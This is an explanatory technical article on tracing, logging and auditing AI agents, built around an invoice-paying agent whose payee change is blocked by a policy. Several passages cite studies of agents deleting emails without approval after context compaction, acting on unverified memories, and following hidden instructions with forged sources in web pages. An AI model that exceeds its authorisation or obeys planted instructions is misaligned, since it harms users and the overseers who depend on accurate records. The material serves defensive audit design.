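# Observability and audit of AI agents: traces, security logs and records of agents stopping themselves

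## What an agent does and what its records must answer

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, which are software that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a file, a database, an inbox or a bank's payment service. Usually nobody watches these steps as they happen, so anyone who later wants to know what the agent did, whether it had permission, or why it stopped partway depends on records. Engineers and auditors have long kept records of ordinary software, but agents need more of them, partly because of how they run.

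### The agent loop

Agents from different vendors run on much the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command with its arguments. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from its start to its final state.

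The model only produces text. Except for tools that the model's provider may run on its own servers, every effect on the outside world goes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to keep records and refuse calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, describes how developers can attach code that checks a tool call before it runs. If that code rejects the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

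In these designs the harness sends the history again with every call. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents a similar coding agent, describes each pass through the loop as exactly one model call, which carries all the earlier messages, tool calls and results. The prompt therefore keeps growing. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers and use up the context window, the largest amount of text that one model call can handle. Before that happens, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's harnesses replace the older history with something shorter. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the run may be lost. The prompt at step 40 may then differ from what happened in steps 1 to 39, and an investigator needs to know both.

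A harness can also start more agents. Anthropic has described a harness that divides the building of an application among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, over sessions of several hours. In Anthropic's toolkit, an agent can start a sub-agent to do part of its task. The sub-agent begins with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response. If it reads forty emails and reports "nothing unusual", only those two words enter the main agent's history. The emails appear only in the sub-agent's own record, if someone kept one.

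### The invoice agent

Suppose a company's accounts department gives an agent 12 supplier invoices to pay, each for up to $10,000. The agent can read the invoices and the department's email, and can call the payment system. It pays the first six without incident.

While handling invoice 7, for $9,400, the agent reads an email asking it to change the supplier's bank account. Suppliers sometimes change banks, but such emails are also a common form of fraud, and nothing in the agent's prompt shows whether this one is genuine. The agent requests the change. A policy, here a rule in code outside the model, denies the request because the agent is authorized to pay these invoices but not to change where a supplier's money goes. The harness passes the refusal back to the model.

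The agent does not look for another way to make the change. It leaves invoice 7 unpaid, does not start on invoice 8, and ends the run by explaining the request in a message and asking a human what to do.

### What ordinary monitoring misses

A web server answers each request with a status code, and 200 means the request succeeded. Monitoring tools such as Datadog and Prometheus count those codes, time the responses and track processor and memory load. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services built on language models, points out that such tools treat a model's reply as a success if it arrives with a 200 and within the expected time, whatever it contains.

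Suppose the company had no policy on bank details, and the agent changed the supplier's account and paid $9,400 to a stranger. The model's provider would return HTTP 200 for every call, the supplier database and payment service would accept the well-formed edit and payment, and every chart on the operations dashboard would stay green.

This gap existed before agents. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains a common standard for monitoring data, gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks on them. The shop's programmers can write a test for that. An agent is harder to test because its correct next step depends on its whole history, and an error can surface long after its cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes a pattern in which an out-of-date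 memory record at step 3 shows up as a failure at step 18. Some products store every prompt and reply, but according to *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), somebody still has to read the stored replies one by one to notice that their quality has slipped.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides some field evidence from a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs, with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 further automated checks. Over eight weeks, he documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator showed no problem. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and in roughly 70% of cases a person reading the output finally noticed. In one incident, a malformed character caused an error, and a logging bug put the error message where the model expected research notes. The model then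 wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), which the system delivered as a routine digest.

The owner studied only one system, his own, and included only silent incidents, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often agents fail this way. They are good evidence that a system can pass thousands of checks while failures go undetected for weeks.

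### Logs, metrics, traces and the SIEM

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry divides it into three forms. A log is a timestamped message, such as a line recording that a policy denied a change of payee at 10:42. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as denied tool calls per hour. A trace records one request from start to finish. It consists of spans, each of which covers a single operation and holds its name, timing and some descriptive fields. Spans nest inside one another, so a trace forms a tree.

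For an agent, the natural trace is one run. The root span covers the whole invoice job, and each model call and tool call has a span beneath it. The trace shows the refused change of payee between the reading of the email and the closing message to the human. The log line alone lacks that context, and the metric holds even less information because it only goes up by one.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how well this structure fits agents. *Towards an Agent Operating System* argues that the right unit of observation is unsettled, because a single model call is too small to explain anything and capturing a complete run takes a lot of resources. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) keeps the tree of spans and sorts its contents into three kinds of record: the agent's operations, its reasoning as far as the model's text reveals it, and its contact with outside systems. The paper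 reports no evaluation of this design, so we don't know whether the extra records help anyone find faults faster.

Traces usually go to the engineers who run the agent. A security team instead uses a SIEM (security information and event management) system to collect, correlate and search logs from across the organisation and to raise alerts. The denied change of payee would be a single event there, valuable because the team could compare it with other logs. For example, a search of the mail server's logs might show that the same sender had written to two other departments that morning.

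### Observability and auditability

OpenTelemetry defines observability as the ability to understand a system from the outside by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings. For example, a decent trace lets the accounts department find out in a minute that a policy refused a change of payee. The person asking is normally the operator, who trusts the data and wants to fix something.

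The supplier may complain about the unpaid invoice, or an insurer may want proof that the control existed on the day. Neither has any reason to take the operator's word, and the operator could have edited the log, so they need auditability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. It gives developers the job of logging inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, and deployers the job of protecting the logs against tampering. When several agents work together, it gives the operator of the layer that coordinates them the job of keeping the trail coherent. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, and an operator's dashboard cannot provide that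 independence.

*Right to History* (2026) splits the problem into knowing what happened, proving it to third parties, and verifying that the actions stayed within authorised bounds. It argues that researchers and companies have built rules and approval switches for agents, but not the evidence to go with them.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that good observability is not enough. A dashboard may record every prompt and tool name but still lack approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against later edits. The paper also describes three possible results when a record is checked against a machine-checkable rule, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user": comply, violate or undecidable. If the rule depends on a field, such as approval, that is missing from every relevant step, the result is undecidable however many events the record holds.

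Their survey of earlier work found only two approaches with any form of tamper-evident record, meaning one in which later changes can be detected. They scored the approaches against their own framework, and they acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. The argument about missing fields does not depend on the survey results or on such an audit.

### Five questions

Nian and colleagues' auditor asks what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Every answer depends on trustworthy evidence, and the auditor judges compliance at the end. A more concrete set of questions is useful for deciding what to record about a run.

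1. Who authorised the run, and for what? *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) asks for a clear causal chain from the human who delegated the task, through the agent's planning, to each action. Such chains break easily when agents delegate to each other: a log may contain agent B's call to an outside service and no sign that agent A set the task. The scope of the authority matters as much as its source. Invoice 7 is under the $10,000 limit, so an auditor who knew only the limit would see nothing wrong with paying $9,400 into a new account.

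2. What did the agent read? The email prompted the request for a new bank account, and a bare list of actions would leave that request unexplained. Wu reports a stranger case. An automated alert ended up in his assistant's chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later he asked about something unrelated, and the model told him to give a system program full access to his disk. Nothing in his question accounts for that reply, whereas the stored alert does.

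3. What did the agent do? An entry that a database call took place, without the query or the data that came back, does not let anyone reconstruct the action. The agent's own account is not enough either. Anthropic, in guidance on testing agents, separates the transcript of a trial from its outcome: the agent may write that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the six paid invoices, the equivalent is the bank's ledger.

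4. What did the controls prevent? A blocked attempt is an action outside the agent's authorisation that it tried and a control stopped. An out-of-scope effect is a change in the world outside that authorisation that did occur. The invoice run has one blocked attempt and no out-of-scope effect, and an auditor can establish the first fact only if the refusal left a record. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version. If the log omits the block, the retry looks like a clean first try. An empty record is ambiguous too. During the longest failure in Wu's study, 60 days of broken backups, the operating system was also denying access to the diagnostic tools. They returned nothing, and the system filed nothing as normal.

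5. Why did the run end? The agent may have finished, hit a limit, crashed, stopped itself or met an external stop, in which a person, policy, monitor or limit ends or pauses the run. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade-press checklist for heads of security, includes identities, inputs, outputs and policy enforcement, but for the end of a session it names only the time. Anthropic's toolkit goes further and attaches a result type to each run, with separate values for a turn limit, a spending limit and an error, and "success" for a normal finish. The loop finishes normally whenever the model replies without a tool call, and that reply can be a question to the user. On that description, an agent that stopped at invoice 7 to ask for help would get the same "success" as one that had paid all twelve.

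## Traces: the spans and attributes an agent should emit

People outside the team that built an agent can only use its traces if they know what the fields mean. OpenTelemetry publishes agreed names for operations and fields, called semantic conventions, including a set for generative AI. Without these conventions, two teams can send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means, as Wang notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article on the blog of TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor. OpenTelemetry gives the generative AI conventions the status "Development", so names may still change.

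### Which span carries what

A span's fields are called attributes, and each has one of four requirement levels. The code that emits a span must always fill in required attributes, and must fill in conditionally required ones when a stated condition holds, such as the operation ending in an error. It should fill in recommended attributes by default, and it leaves out opt-in attributes unless the operator switches them on.

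The table covers four kinds of span defined in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. It leaves out a few minor attributes, such as port numbers.

| Span | Trigger | Required | Conditionally required | Recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Someone creates an agent, usually on a remote service | Operation, provider | Agent id, name, version and description; model requested; error type | Server address | System instructions |
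| `invoke_agent` | A program calls an agent, remotely or in its own process | Operation, provider | The same, plus conversation id | Token counts, finish reasons, model settings | Messages in and out, system instructions, tool definitions |
| `invoke_workflow` | A program starts a process that groups several agents | Operation | Workflow name, error type | None | Messages in and out |
| Model call (`chat` and similar) | A program asks a model for a reply or a tool call | Operation, provider | Conversation id, model requested, error type | Model that answered, response id, token counts, finish reasons, model settings | Messages in and out, system instructions, tool definitions |

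An agent span needs the agent's name and version only if they are available, which usually means that a developer supplied them. If the accounts department's developer supplied neither, a trace of the invoice run could follow the conventions exactly and record little more than that some agent ran on some provider's model. Nobody could then tell whether the run came before or after last Tuesday's change to the agent's instructions. The conversation id is also required only if it is available, and developers whose harness manages its own history may have to add it themselves. Honeycomb, which sells a service for storing and searching traces, is stricter. Its documentation requires the conversation id, agent name and operation name on agent spans.

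A model-call span has no standard attribute for the agent. An investigator finds out which agent made the call by following the link to the parent span, so if that link is broken, they may not be able to tell.

The model that answers a request can differ from the one requested. In OpenTelemetry's example, `gpt-4-0613`, a dated version, answers a request for `gpt-4`. Anyone who wants to repeat the call needs the name of the model that answered. An earlier edition of OpenTelemetry's agent page recommended recording that name on the `invoke_agent` span too, but the later edition doesn't, so an investigator now has to look at each model call. OpenTelemetry also warns that the recorded provider may not be the actual one, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models.

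Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Providers often cache a prompt they have already processed so that they don't have to process it again. The input token count should already include these cached tokens, so an analyst who adds the separate cache counts to it will count the cached tokens twice.

The finish reason records why the model stopped generating text, such as `stop` for a natural end or `length` for a limit on the reply. It describes one reply, not the whole run, so a reader can't learn about the halt at invoice 7 from `stop`, or from the "success" in Anthropic's toolkit.

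Whether a coordinated job should produce an `invoke_workflow` span depends on the framework, the library used to build the agents. CrewAI explicitly groups agents into a "crew", so its instrumentation, the code that produces its telemetry, should emit a workflow span. Google's ADK treats the coordinator as another agent and reports `invoke_agent`, and OpenTelemetry specifies that such frameworks should not emit the workflow span. A search for workflow spans would therefore miss every coordinated job that runs on ADK.

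### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

When the harness runs a tool, it emits an `execute_tool` span. Version 1.41 of the conventions began requiring the span's name to include the tool's name, according to a history of the conventions by the database company Greptime (2026). The tool's arguments and result are content, so they appear only if the operator opts in. Each tool call in a recorded chat history also has an id, which the tool's response repeats, so an investigator can match each result to its request.

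Many tools run on other machines, and agents often reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. MCP has its own conventions, which are also in Development. According to Wang, they define one span for the client that sends a request, another for the server that handles it, a way to link the two spans, and metrics for how long each side took.

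The server span is useful evidence because a different program produces it. When the invoice agent pays a supplier, the harness's span records sending the payment request, and the payment service's span records receiving it. Proof of payment still has to come from the bank's ledger.

Someone has to write or install the instrumentation that emits these spans for each framework and server. A tool without instrumentation leaves a gap in the trace.

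### The invoice run as a tree

Suppose the harness emits the spans above and the payment service is an MCP server with its own instrumentation. The trace would look roughly like this:

```
invoke_agent invoice-agent          conversation id, agent version
├─ chat
├─ execute_tool read_invoice        (invoice 1)
├─ chat
├─ execute_tool pay_invoice
│  └─ tools/call pay_invoice        MCP server span, payment service
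│     ... the same five spans for each of invoices 2 to 6 ...
├─ chat
├─ execute_tool read_invoice        (invoice 7)
├─ chat
├─ execute_tool read_email
├─ chat                             model requests the change of payee
├─ execute_tool change_payee        error type: policy_denied, 10:42
└─ chat                             finish reason: stop
```

The run produces 38 spans: the root, 16 model calls, 15 tool spans and six from the payment service. The harness's tool span also serves as the MCP client span. The notes in brackets are for the reader, because a default trace omits the tool arguments that would supply the invoice numbers.

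The refused call needs the most care because many instrumentations wrap the function that carries out the tool's work. If the harness checks the policy first and refuses, that function never runs and no span appears. The only record of the refusal would then be a message to the model in the prompt for its last call, and recording prompts is opt-in. With default settings, the trace would show one `chat` span followed by another, with no sign of the attempt to change a bank account. To avoid this, the harness can open the `execute_tool` span before it checks the policy.

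Even then, the conventions don't specify how to mark the refusal. The only predefined value for the error type is `_OTHER`, but instrumentations may use their own, and this company made up `policy_denied`. Another company might leave the error type empty and treat the refusal as an ordinary result, because the harness worked as designed. A search for errors would find only the first company's refusal.

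Cloudflare's *Tracing*, the documentation for its agent platform, gives a working example of a similar tree. An `invoke_agent` span covers one turn (a request and its response), and the spans beneath it cover model calls, tool runs and requests for human approval. Each turn gets its own trace, so if the accounts manager replied to the invoice agent the next morning, the reply would start a second trace, linked to the first mainly by the conversation id.

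### How spans in different programs join up

Inside one program, the instrumentation library keeps track of the current span and makes it the parent of the next. When the work moves to another program, the first program has to send that information along. Most systems do this with a web standard called W3C Trace Context. The sender adds a short line of text to its request, containing the trace's id, the current span's id, and a flag for whether the sender is recording the trace. The receiver gives its own spans the same trace id and records the sender's span as their parent. This is how the payment service's span ends up beneath `pay_invoice` in the drawing. The MCP conventions use the same standard.

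A sub-agent needs the same treatment. *AI Agent Observability*, a guide from Sentry, which sells error monitoring, shows a research agent handing its work to a writing agent through a tool call, with the writing agent's `invoke_agent` span beneath that call. If both agents run in one process, the library may arrange this automatically. If the harness starts the sub-agent as a separate program on the same machine, there may be no web request to carry the line of text. For such cases, OpenTelemetry has added code to its tools for the Go programming language that passes the context in environment variables, the settings a new program receives from the one that started it.

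If any program drops the context, the next one starts a new trace with a new id. The spans of the email-reading sub-agent, for example, would form a separate tree with no parent and no record of why it read forty emails. An investigator could try to match the two traces by time, but would be guessing if twenty agents were running at once. The original run's totals would also leave out the tokens the sub-agent used.

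If the harness passes a shared conversation id to the sub-agent, the id shows that the two traces belong together, but not which step in one started the other.

A missing span can therefore mean that the request never left the harness, or that the server received it but lost the trace context. The refused `change_payee` call has no payment-service span beneath it, which fits either explanation. To rule out the second, the auditor needs to search the server's own records for orphaned spans from around 10:42.

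### Why prompts and arguments are opt-in

By default, a trace that follows the conventions contains no prompts, replies, tool arguments or tool results. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, an introduction for developers, describes all of these as recorded only when the operator opts in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older edition, lists privacy and size among the reasons. Users type personal information into prompts and may not want it in a monitoring system, which typically has more readers than the payment system. Long texts can also exceed what programming languages and telemetry systems can handle in practice.

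Trace size is a bigger problem for agents than for single model calls because the harness resends the whole history with each call. If a run makes 40 model calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt, the run contains 40,000 tokens of text. But if every model-call span stores its full prompt, the trace holds 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 40,000 = 820,000 tokens, more than twenty times as much.

In the invoice run, the default trace records that the agent read an email and then asked for a change of payee, but it omits the email's text and the new account number. From this trace, the auditor can't answer the second question, what the agent read.

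Operators can also record only some of the content. Two of the integrations in Cloudflare's documentation have separate switches for messages and for tool arguments and results, so a company could record the arguments of `change_payee` and leave out the conversation around it. Not all products follow the conventions' cautious approach. Of the frameworks that Cloudflare supports, Think stores no content by default, while Flue stores messages, instructions, tool arguments and results unless the developer turns this off. Operators should check the default in the product they have installed before assuming that its traces are safe or complete.

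The content can also be stored outside the trace. The conventions include an optional event that can carry the chat history, inputs and outputs of a model call, although Wang notes that not every programming language supports it yet. An operator can also write the content to a separate store with tighter access rules and put only a reference on the span. For the invoice run, the `read_email` span might hold the stored email's key and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its text. An engineer investigating slow runs would see the key but could not open the email, while an auditor with permission could fetch it and recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. Each prompt can also list references to stored messages, which removes most of the repetition. This works only if the store keeps the content at least as long as the trace, and the operator still has to decide what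 to redact and how long to keep it.

### Sampling

A busy system produces more traces than its operator wants to pay to store, so many operators keep only a sample. In head sampling, the first program decides at random whether to keep a trace when the trace begins, say with a 1% chance of keeping it, and passes the decision on in the flag that travels with the trace context. If every program follows the flag, the system keeps or drops the trace as a whole.

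Head sampling is cheap and works well for common events. An operator who wants the average duration of a model call loses little by measuring 1% of a million calls. For rare events it works badly. Suppose policies refuse ten tool calls a day, each in a different run, and the sampler keeps each run with probability 0.01. The chance that it keeps none of the ten is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904,

or about 90%. The chance of keeping none in a week, over 70 refusals, is still about 49%. In a month of 300 refusals the operator would keep three on average, and those would be a random three, with no preference for the one that involved a supplier's bank account.

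A better head sampler can't do much about this, because it has to decide before anything has happened. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that a program should set when a span starts so that a sampler can use them. For a remote agent, these are the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. A sampler could use them to keep more of the runs on a new model, but not to predict that the agent will read a suspicious email at invoice 7.

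With tail sampling, the choice of which traces to keep comes later. Programs send all their spans to a collector, a separate program that receives telemetry and forwards it to storage. The collector holds each trace's spans for a while, then applies rules, such as keeping every trace with an error and 1% of the rest. This can keep the invoice run's trace if the refused span has an error type that the rule matches.

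Tail sampling is harder for agents than for web requests. A web request usually ends within seconds, but an agent's run can last for hours. A collector that decides whether to keep a trace thirty seconds after its first span arrives would decide on the invoice run while the agent was still paying the early suppliers. Waiting longer takes more memory. If trace context is lost, the collector decides on each fragment separately. When a sub-agent triggers the refusal, the collector may then keep the sub-agent's fragment and discard the main agent's, which holds the reason for the task.

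Security events should therefore bypass sampling. The harness should write each refusal as a separate log entry, with the trace and span ids, and send it by a route that isn't sampled. An event attached to the span would be lost if the span were dropped. Ten extra log entries a day add almost no overhead. Each entry has to make sense without the trace, which may be gone by the time anyone looks for it. The harness should also count refusals as they occur, because a count taken from the stored traces would miss about 99% of them under head sampling at 1%.

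### An unfinished standard

Articles from mid-2026 differ on whether the conventions are stable. In June, Business Tech Navigator presented them as a settled standard, with a hierarchy of spans that starts from one called `gen_ai.system`. But `gen_ai.system` was an attribute for the provider, never a span, and version 1.37 had already replaced it with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

OpenTelemetry's own pages still listed the conventions' status as Development in May 2026. A working group started on them in April 2024, and Greptime's history shows changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. An early design emitted a separate event for every chat message, so long conversations produced many events that were hard to search. Version 1.37 reworked how chat history is recorded. Version 1.39 added MCP, and version 1.41 added the workflow span and split `invoke_agent` into remote and in-process forms.

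OpenTelemetry then moved the conventions out of the main set and into a separate repository, leaving a short notice, *Moved*, on the old page. Wang dates the move to June 2026. The main repository now marks the old definitions as deprecated, which is likely to confuse readers, but Wang explains that this is only because they moved. The new repository's front page lists no published releases and has "TODO" in place of the schema address, the link that lets telemetry declare which edition it follows. On 21 August 2026, Wang also found no official release and the status still at Development. There may have been a release since then, but the repository is better evidence than an article that uses an abandoned field name.

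Vendors have not waited for a stable version. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that sends traces from its Claude platform to customers' own OpenTelemetry tools, as Smith reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026).

Early adopters of the conventions have to handle several versions at once. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that existing instrumentations that emit version 1.36 or older should keep doing so by default, and switch only if the operator sets a particular environment variable. A company with two agents may therefore receive `gen_ai.system` from one and `gen_ai.provider.name` from the other. A search on the newer name would then miss the first agent's data without returning an error.

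One remedy is to translate old names into new ones at the collector, before the data reaches storage. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) sets out a configuration that does this and also redacts sensitive content. Another remedy is to catch the mismatch before release with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that checks emitted telemetry against the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write the instrumentation for a framework, Weaver checks the output, and engineers review the plan and the code. Such a check can catch a misnamed attribute, but it is much less likely to detect that the harness emitted no span when it refused the change of payee, so the company needs its own test that triggers a refusal and looks for the span.

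## What standard traces leave out: context, memory, delegation and reasoning

The spans described so far record operations, such as model calls and tool runs. Much of what goes wrong in a long run happens between operations, when the harness moves text from one place to another. It may copy an email into the prompt, summarize forty steps, or save a note for next month. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls each movement a state transfer and argues that the harness should record every one.

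### Eight transfers between four stores

In this scheme, an agent draws on four stores. The working context is the prompt and the KV cache, which holds the model server's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. Session history is the full transcript of the run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. Persistent memory holds notes that outlast the run. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as the payment service. The harness keeps approvals and the audit log separately, where the agent can't change them.

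| Transfer | What happens | What the record should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool's result enters the prompt | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, a hash of the content, the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories enter the prompt | A hash of each, the memories admitted, the rules that have a matching control in code |
| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older steps | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, a pointer to the full transcript and its hash |
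| Memory write | Text from the run enters persistent memory | Source text and its labels, the writer, how much authority the entry has, any verification |
| Consolidation | The harness merges notes into lasting entries | Source entries, authority label, entries replaced or revoked |
| Action | A tool call changes the environment | Tool, arguments, inputs, time, permission, approval and how often the agent has used it |
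| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Ids of the restored snapshots and of the server's cache, effects that had already happened |
| Delegation | A sub-agent receives a task and some of the state | Task, inputs and permissions passed on, the result that came back |

OpenTelemetry's conventions now name memory operations, so a standard trace can show that a memory write happened. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the standard fields still leave out trust labels, the constraints that a summary dropped, and the link between a restored snapshot and the server's cache.

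A transfer can fail by letting in content that nobody checked. At invoice 7, for example, the harness puts a stranger's email in the same prompt as the company's instructions. Memory can spread such content further. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and recalled them later on other websites.

A trust label helps only if the content can't forge it. The email could contain the line "verified by the accounts department". In another cited study, one planted line defeated a naive check of sources in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness should take the label from its own tool call and ignore any statement in the returned text about where that text came from.

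### Constraints and sources lost in rewriting

A transfer can also lose content, and compaction is the best-measured case. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue." In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted emails without approval afterwards. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13.

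The summary lost the user's instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75, and in 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived. An auditor who looked only for unwanted deletions would miss the 47 sessions in which the instruction was lost but the agent happened not to delete any emails.

The researchers then planted 15 constraints in 50 long histories from each of three sources and tested several compaction methods. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of history and the summarising prompt. Summaries of shorter histories kept more, and marking a constraint as important helped somewhat. For two of the three sources, the researchers stitched the histories together from shorter conversations, so 17% is a poor estimate for real sessions. But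 they also tested 126 constraints already present in real requests to coding agents, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

To fix this, they had a small model copy any constraints from each user message into a separate list, which the harness adds to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the planted constraints. An auditor can also compare the list with the summary to see what went missing. Shah and Kathrotia recommend building the list from trusted user messages before any outside content arrives, so that an email can't alter it. A simple text match can check whether an invoice number survived, but checking whether a paraphrase still carries a constraint takes another model call, which costs money and can go wrong.

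Suppose the accounts manager had also told the invoice agent to ask before paying any supplier that had recently changed banks. Compaction could remove that instruction during a run of 400 invoices, but the rule against changing payees would survive because it is in code. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 84–96% of the security rules in the instruction files examined had no matching control in the harness.

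When an agent's memory is consolidated, a claim can be kept without a record of its source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse. If a third-party report mentions that the user lives in Seattle, the harness may store "The user lives in Seattle", as it would if the user had said so. A later agent can then update the user's profile based on that entry.

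The researchers built 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but the user stated it in only one. They ran these through 49 combinations of memory-writing method and model, and found authority collapse in 48. The remaining combination avoided it by storing none of the unauthorised claims. Across all combinations, the memory writers stored 26.0% of the unauthorised claims. They stored about two thirds of these, or 17.8% of all unauthorised claims, in a form that implied too much authority.

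In a test that ran from the original history to the final tool call, agents took an unauthorised action in 16.9% of cases. When the harness predicted a source label and stored it with each memory, the rate fell to zero, and success on legitimate tasks barely changed (39.7% before, 40.0% after). Because that success rate is low, the test is limited evidence about memory systems that work well. Still, the same risk applies to the invoice agent. If it saved "supplier 7 has a new bank account" without noting that the claim came from an unverified email, it could treat the fraud as fact in next month's run.

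### Rollbacks that restore too little

A harness that detects a mistake may return to an earlier step and retry. Removing the later steps from the prompt does not recall a sent email or undo a payment, and data from those steps may remain on the model's server. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of openly available models in which the server kept its KV cache after the harness abandoned a branch of the run. The leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request.

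Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The problem arises when a server keeps a session's state across the rollback, and an operator who uses a commercial model may be unable to tell whether it does. In that case, Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the harness record the cache's state as unknown and resend the whole prompt.

### The lineage of the payee change

Lineage is the set of recorded links from an action back to its inputs. Shah and Kathrotia propose one record format for all eight transfers, with ids and hashes for the pieces of text that go in and come out. An auditor can follow these ids backwards. For the refused change of payee, three records are enough:

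```
record 42   observation         10:41:52    previous record: 5be1…
  producing call     read_email, run by the harness
  output             segment 88, the email       hash 9f2c…
  labels             source: outside sender; trust: low; confidential

record 43   context assembly    10:41:53    previous record: c07a…
  inputs             instructions, tool list, earlier steps,
                     invoice 7 (segment 85), email (segment 88)
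  output             prompt 15                   hash 77d0…

record 44   action              10:42:00    previous record: 1e94…
  requested by       model, in reply to prompt 15
  authority          invoice job, accounts manager
  tool               change_payee
  arguments          supplier 7, new account number (stored separately)
  argument source    account number appears in segment 88 only
  approval           none
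  check              payee policy, no model call: denied
  effect             none
```

The "previous record" entries are hashes that chain the records together, so that later edits become detectable.

The auditor starts from the refusal in record 44 and works back to the prompt the model was answering, then to the email in that prompt, then to the call that fetched the email and the low trust label the harness gave it.

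These links alone don't show which part of a prompt influenced a decision, because a model reads its whole prompt at once. Record 43 shows that the email could have influenced the request, but so could everything else in prompt 15. The "argument source" line narrows this down. The harness searched the prompt for the new account number and found it only in the email, so the number almost certainly came from there. Many decisions involve no distinctive string to search for. If the agent had skipped an invoice, for example, the auditor would have only the full list of inputs.

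Trust labels can also spread too far. If a summary takes the lowest trust label of anything that went into it, one outside email marks forty steps of history as untrusted. The harness can avoid this by summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

### A test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia wrote software that emits these records and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were benign and included approved privileged actions and clean rollbacks. They injected one fault into each of the other 120, with 20 runs for each of six types: a hidden instruction with a forged source, a constraint dropped during context compaction, a memory stripped of its source, an approval reused after a rollback, a rollback that left the server's cache in place, and a sub-agent that violated its permissions or misused tainted data.

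| Record available | Faulty runs caught | Benign runs flagged | Exact faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Log of tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The checks that need no model missed 10 faulty runs, and in all 10 a summary had lost constraints by paraphrasing them. Model-based checks, when added, caught eight of these runs.

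To see which fields mattered, Shah and Kathrotia removed some and measured how often they could still trace a fault to the exact step. The figure fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, to 65.0% without the approval and cache details, and to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparisons of rewritten text. They ran these tests only for locating faults, so we don't know how much each field helps detect them.

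The records are small and quick to write. They averaged 524 bytes, and the median write time was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for every type except compaction, which took 81.6. If the invoice agent's harness recorded a context assembly before each of its 16 model calls, plus an action and an observation for each of its 15 tool calls, the run would produce 46 records. At these sizes and speeds, they would occupy about 25 kilobytes and add less than a millisecond. These figures exclude the stored emails and prompts, as well as the model-based checks, each of which adds a model call.

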